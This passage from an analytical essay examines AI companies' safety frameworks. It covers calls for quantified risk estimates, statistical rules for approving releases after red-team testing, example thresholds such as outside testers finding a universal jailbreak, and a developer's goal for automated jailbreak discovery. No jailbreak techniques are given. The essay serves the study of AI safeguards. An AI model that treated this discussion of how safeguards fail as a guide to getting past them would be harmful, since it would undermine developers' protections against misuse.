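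They illustrate the problem by adding missing words to companies' sentences. Where Google DeepMind wrote of models "that pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose", because the company knows only what its tests suggest. They argue that several companies treat a test result as the model's actual ability, when it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. They also point out that Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the danger well enough.

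To fix this, they want developers to publish numbers and explain how they arrived at them. These would cover the total risk a company expects to cause, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests give false alarms or miss real dangers, and how much remaining risk it accepts. They argue that even a guess is useful because others can criticise it and the company can update it. Mature fields do this, and they cite NASA, saying it often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would stop.

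Some of this criticism is out of date, because Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks published by March 2025. Anthropic now assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, lists limitations and openly declines to give guarantees. Collman and colleagues also wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of release, and saw no principled reason to expect this to change. Anthropic's record with its biological classifiers up to February 2026 is evidence that this is not a general rule. Their central complaint still applies to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose descriptions of adequate safeguards do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

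A developer could reply that nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted catastrophe, so a published figure would look more scientific than it was. Littlewood and Strigini had a similar worry about claims of extreme software reliability. A company could also pick whatever figure allowed it to release its model, and years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the figure was right.

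This reply is a strong objection to a single figure for total risk, but a weak one to the smaller numbers that Collman and colleagues want. A developer can predict how many hours a new red team will need, or what share of planted weaknesses its testers will find, and learn within weeks whether it was right. If a company's predictions about its safeguards keep failing, it has been too confident, whatever the true risk of catastrophe.

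### Would a demand for proof block every release?

The opposite objection is that nobody could meet a strict standard, as Anthropic argued when the government restricted Fable. Amodei (2026) writes more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that good choices can make them very small. If safeguards had to be proven perfect, the public would lose the benefits of models whose risks might be tiny.

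That is a sound argument against requiring zero risk, but few critics of the frameworks ask for that. The claim that the risk is "very small" also needs support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A framework could specify what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

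A demanding test need not block everyone. Suppose a framework requires 30 skilled people to attack a system separately for a month each. Suppose also that weak safeguards let 10% of such people succeed and strong ones let 1% succeed. The developer has to choose in advance how many successes it will tolerate:

| Rule for approval | Chance that weak safeguards pass | Chance that strong safeguards pass |
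| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody succeeds | 4% | 74% |
| At most one person succeeds | 18% | 96% |

Under the stricter rule, a developer with strong safeguards would usually get approval, and one with weak safeguards almost never would. Under the more lenient rule, nearly all developers with strong safeguards would get approval, but so would almost one in five with weak ones. These are the error rates that Collman and colleagues ask for, and the choice between the rules depends on how bad it would be to reject strong safeguards or approve weak ones. The figures hold only if the testers resemble real attackers, so approval would have to be provisional.

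A framework could use other conditions to decide what happens after release. The limits here are invented, and a developer would have to defend its own:

| What someone finds | What the developer has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Outside testers find a universal jailbreak in less than 200 hours | Delay the release, or restrict access if the model is already out |
| Testers find fewer than 8 of 10 weaknesses that the developer planted | Stop counting their failure to find others as strong evidence |
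| Any group of users has had no classifiers for more than a day without approval | Search the affected conversations and redo the risk estimate |
| An automated attack halves the time a jailbreak takes | Repeat the red-teaming before the next scheduled report |

If a company hasn't written these limits down before testing, it can respond to pressure to release by finding reasons why any failure was minor, and sometimes it will be right. With written limits, it could still argue for an exception, but it would have to do so openly, and someone other than the people who want the release should decide.

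The objection is harder to answer at the highest levels of capability. If a standard requires security that RAND considers currently impossible, every company will fail it. Anthropic responded by turning such requirements into recommendations. A government could instead help companies meet the standard, or conclude that nobody should yet build models that need it. Amodei rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That is an argument for accepting the risk even though the safeguards are inadequate.

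Anthropic has set a safety goal in advance and reported on it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It gave itself until 1 January 2027, expressed only moderate confidence, and specified a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It completed the goal on 6 October with its automated red-teaming system. The criterion still left room for judgement, and the goal covered the search for weaknesses, not how well the safeguards had to withstand it. Missing the deadline would not have delayed any release, because Anthropic does not treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments.
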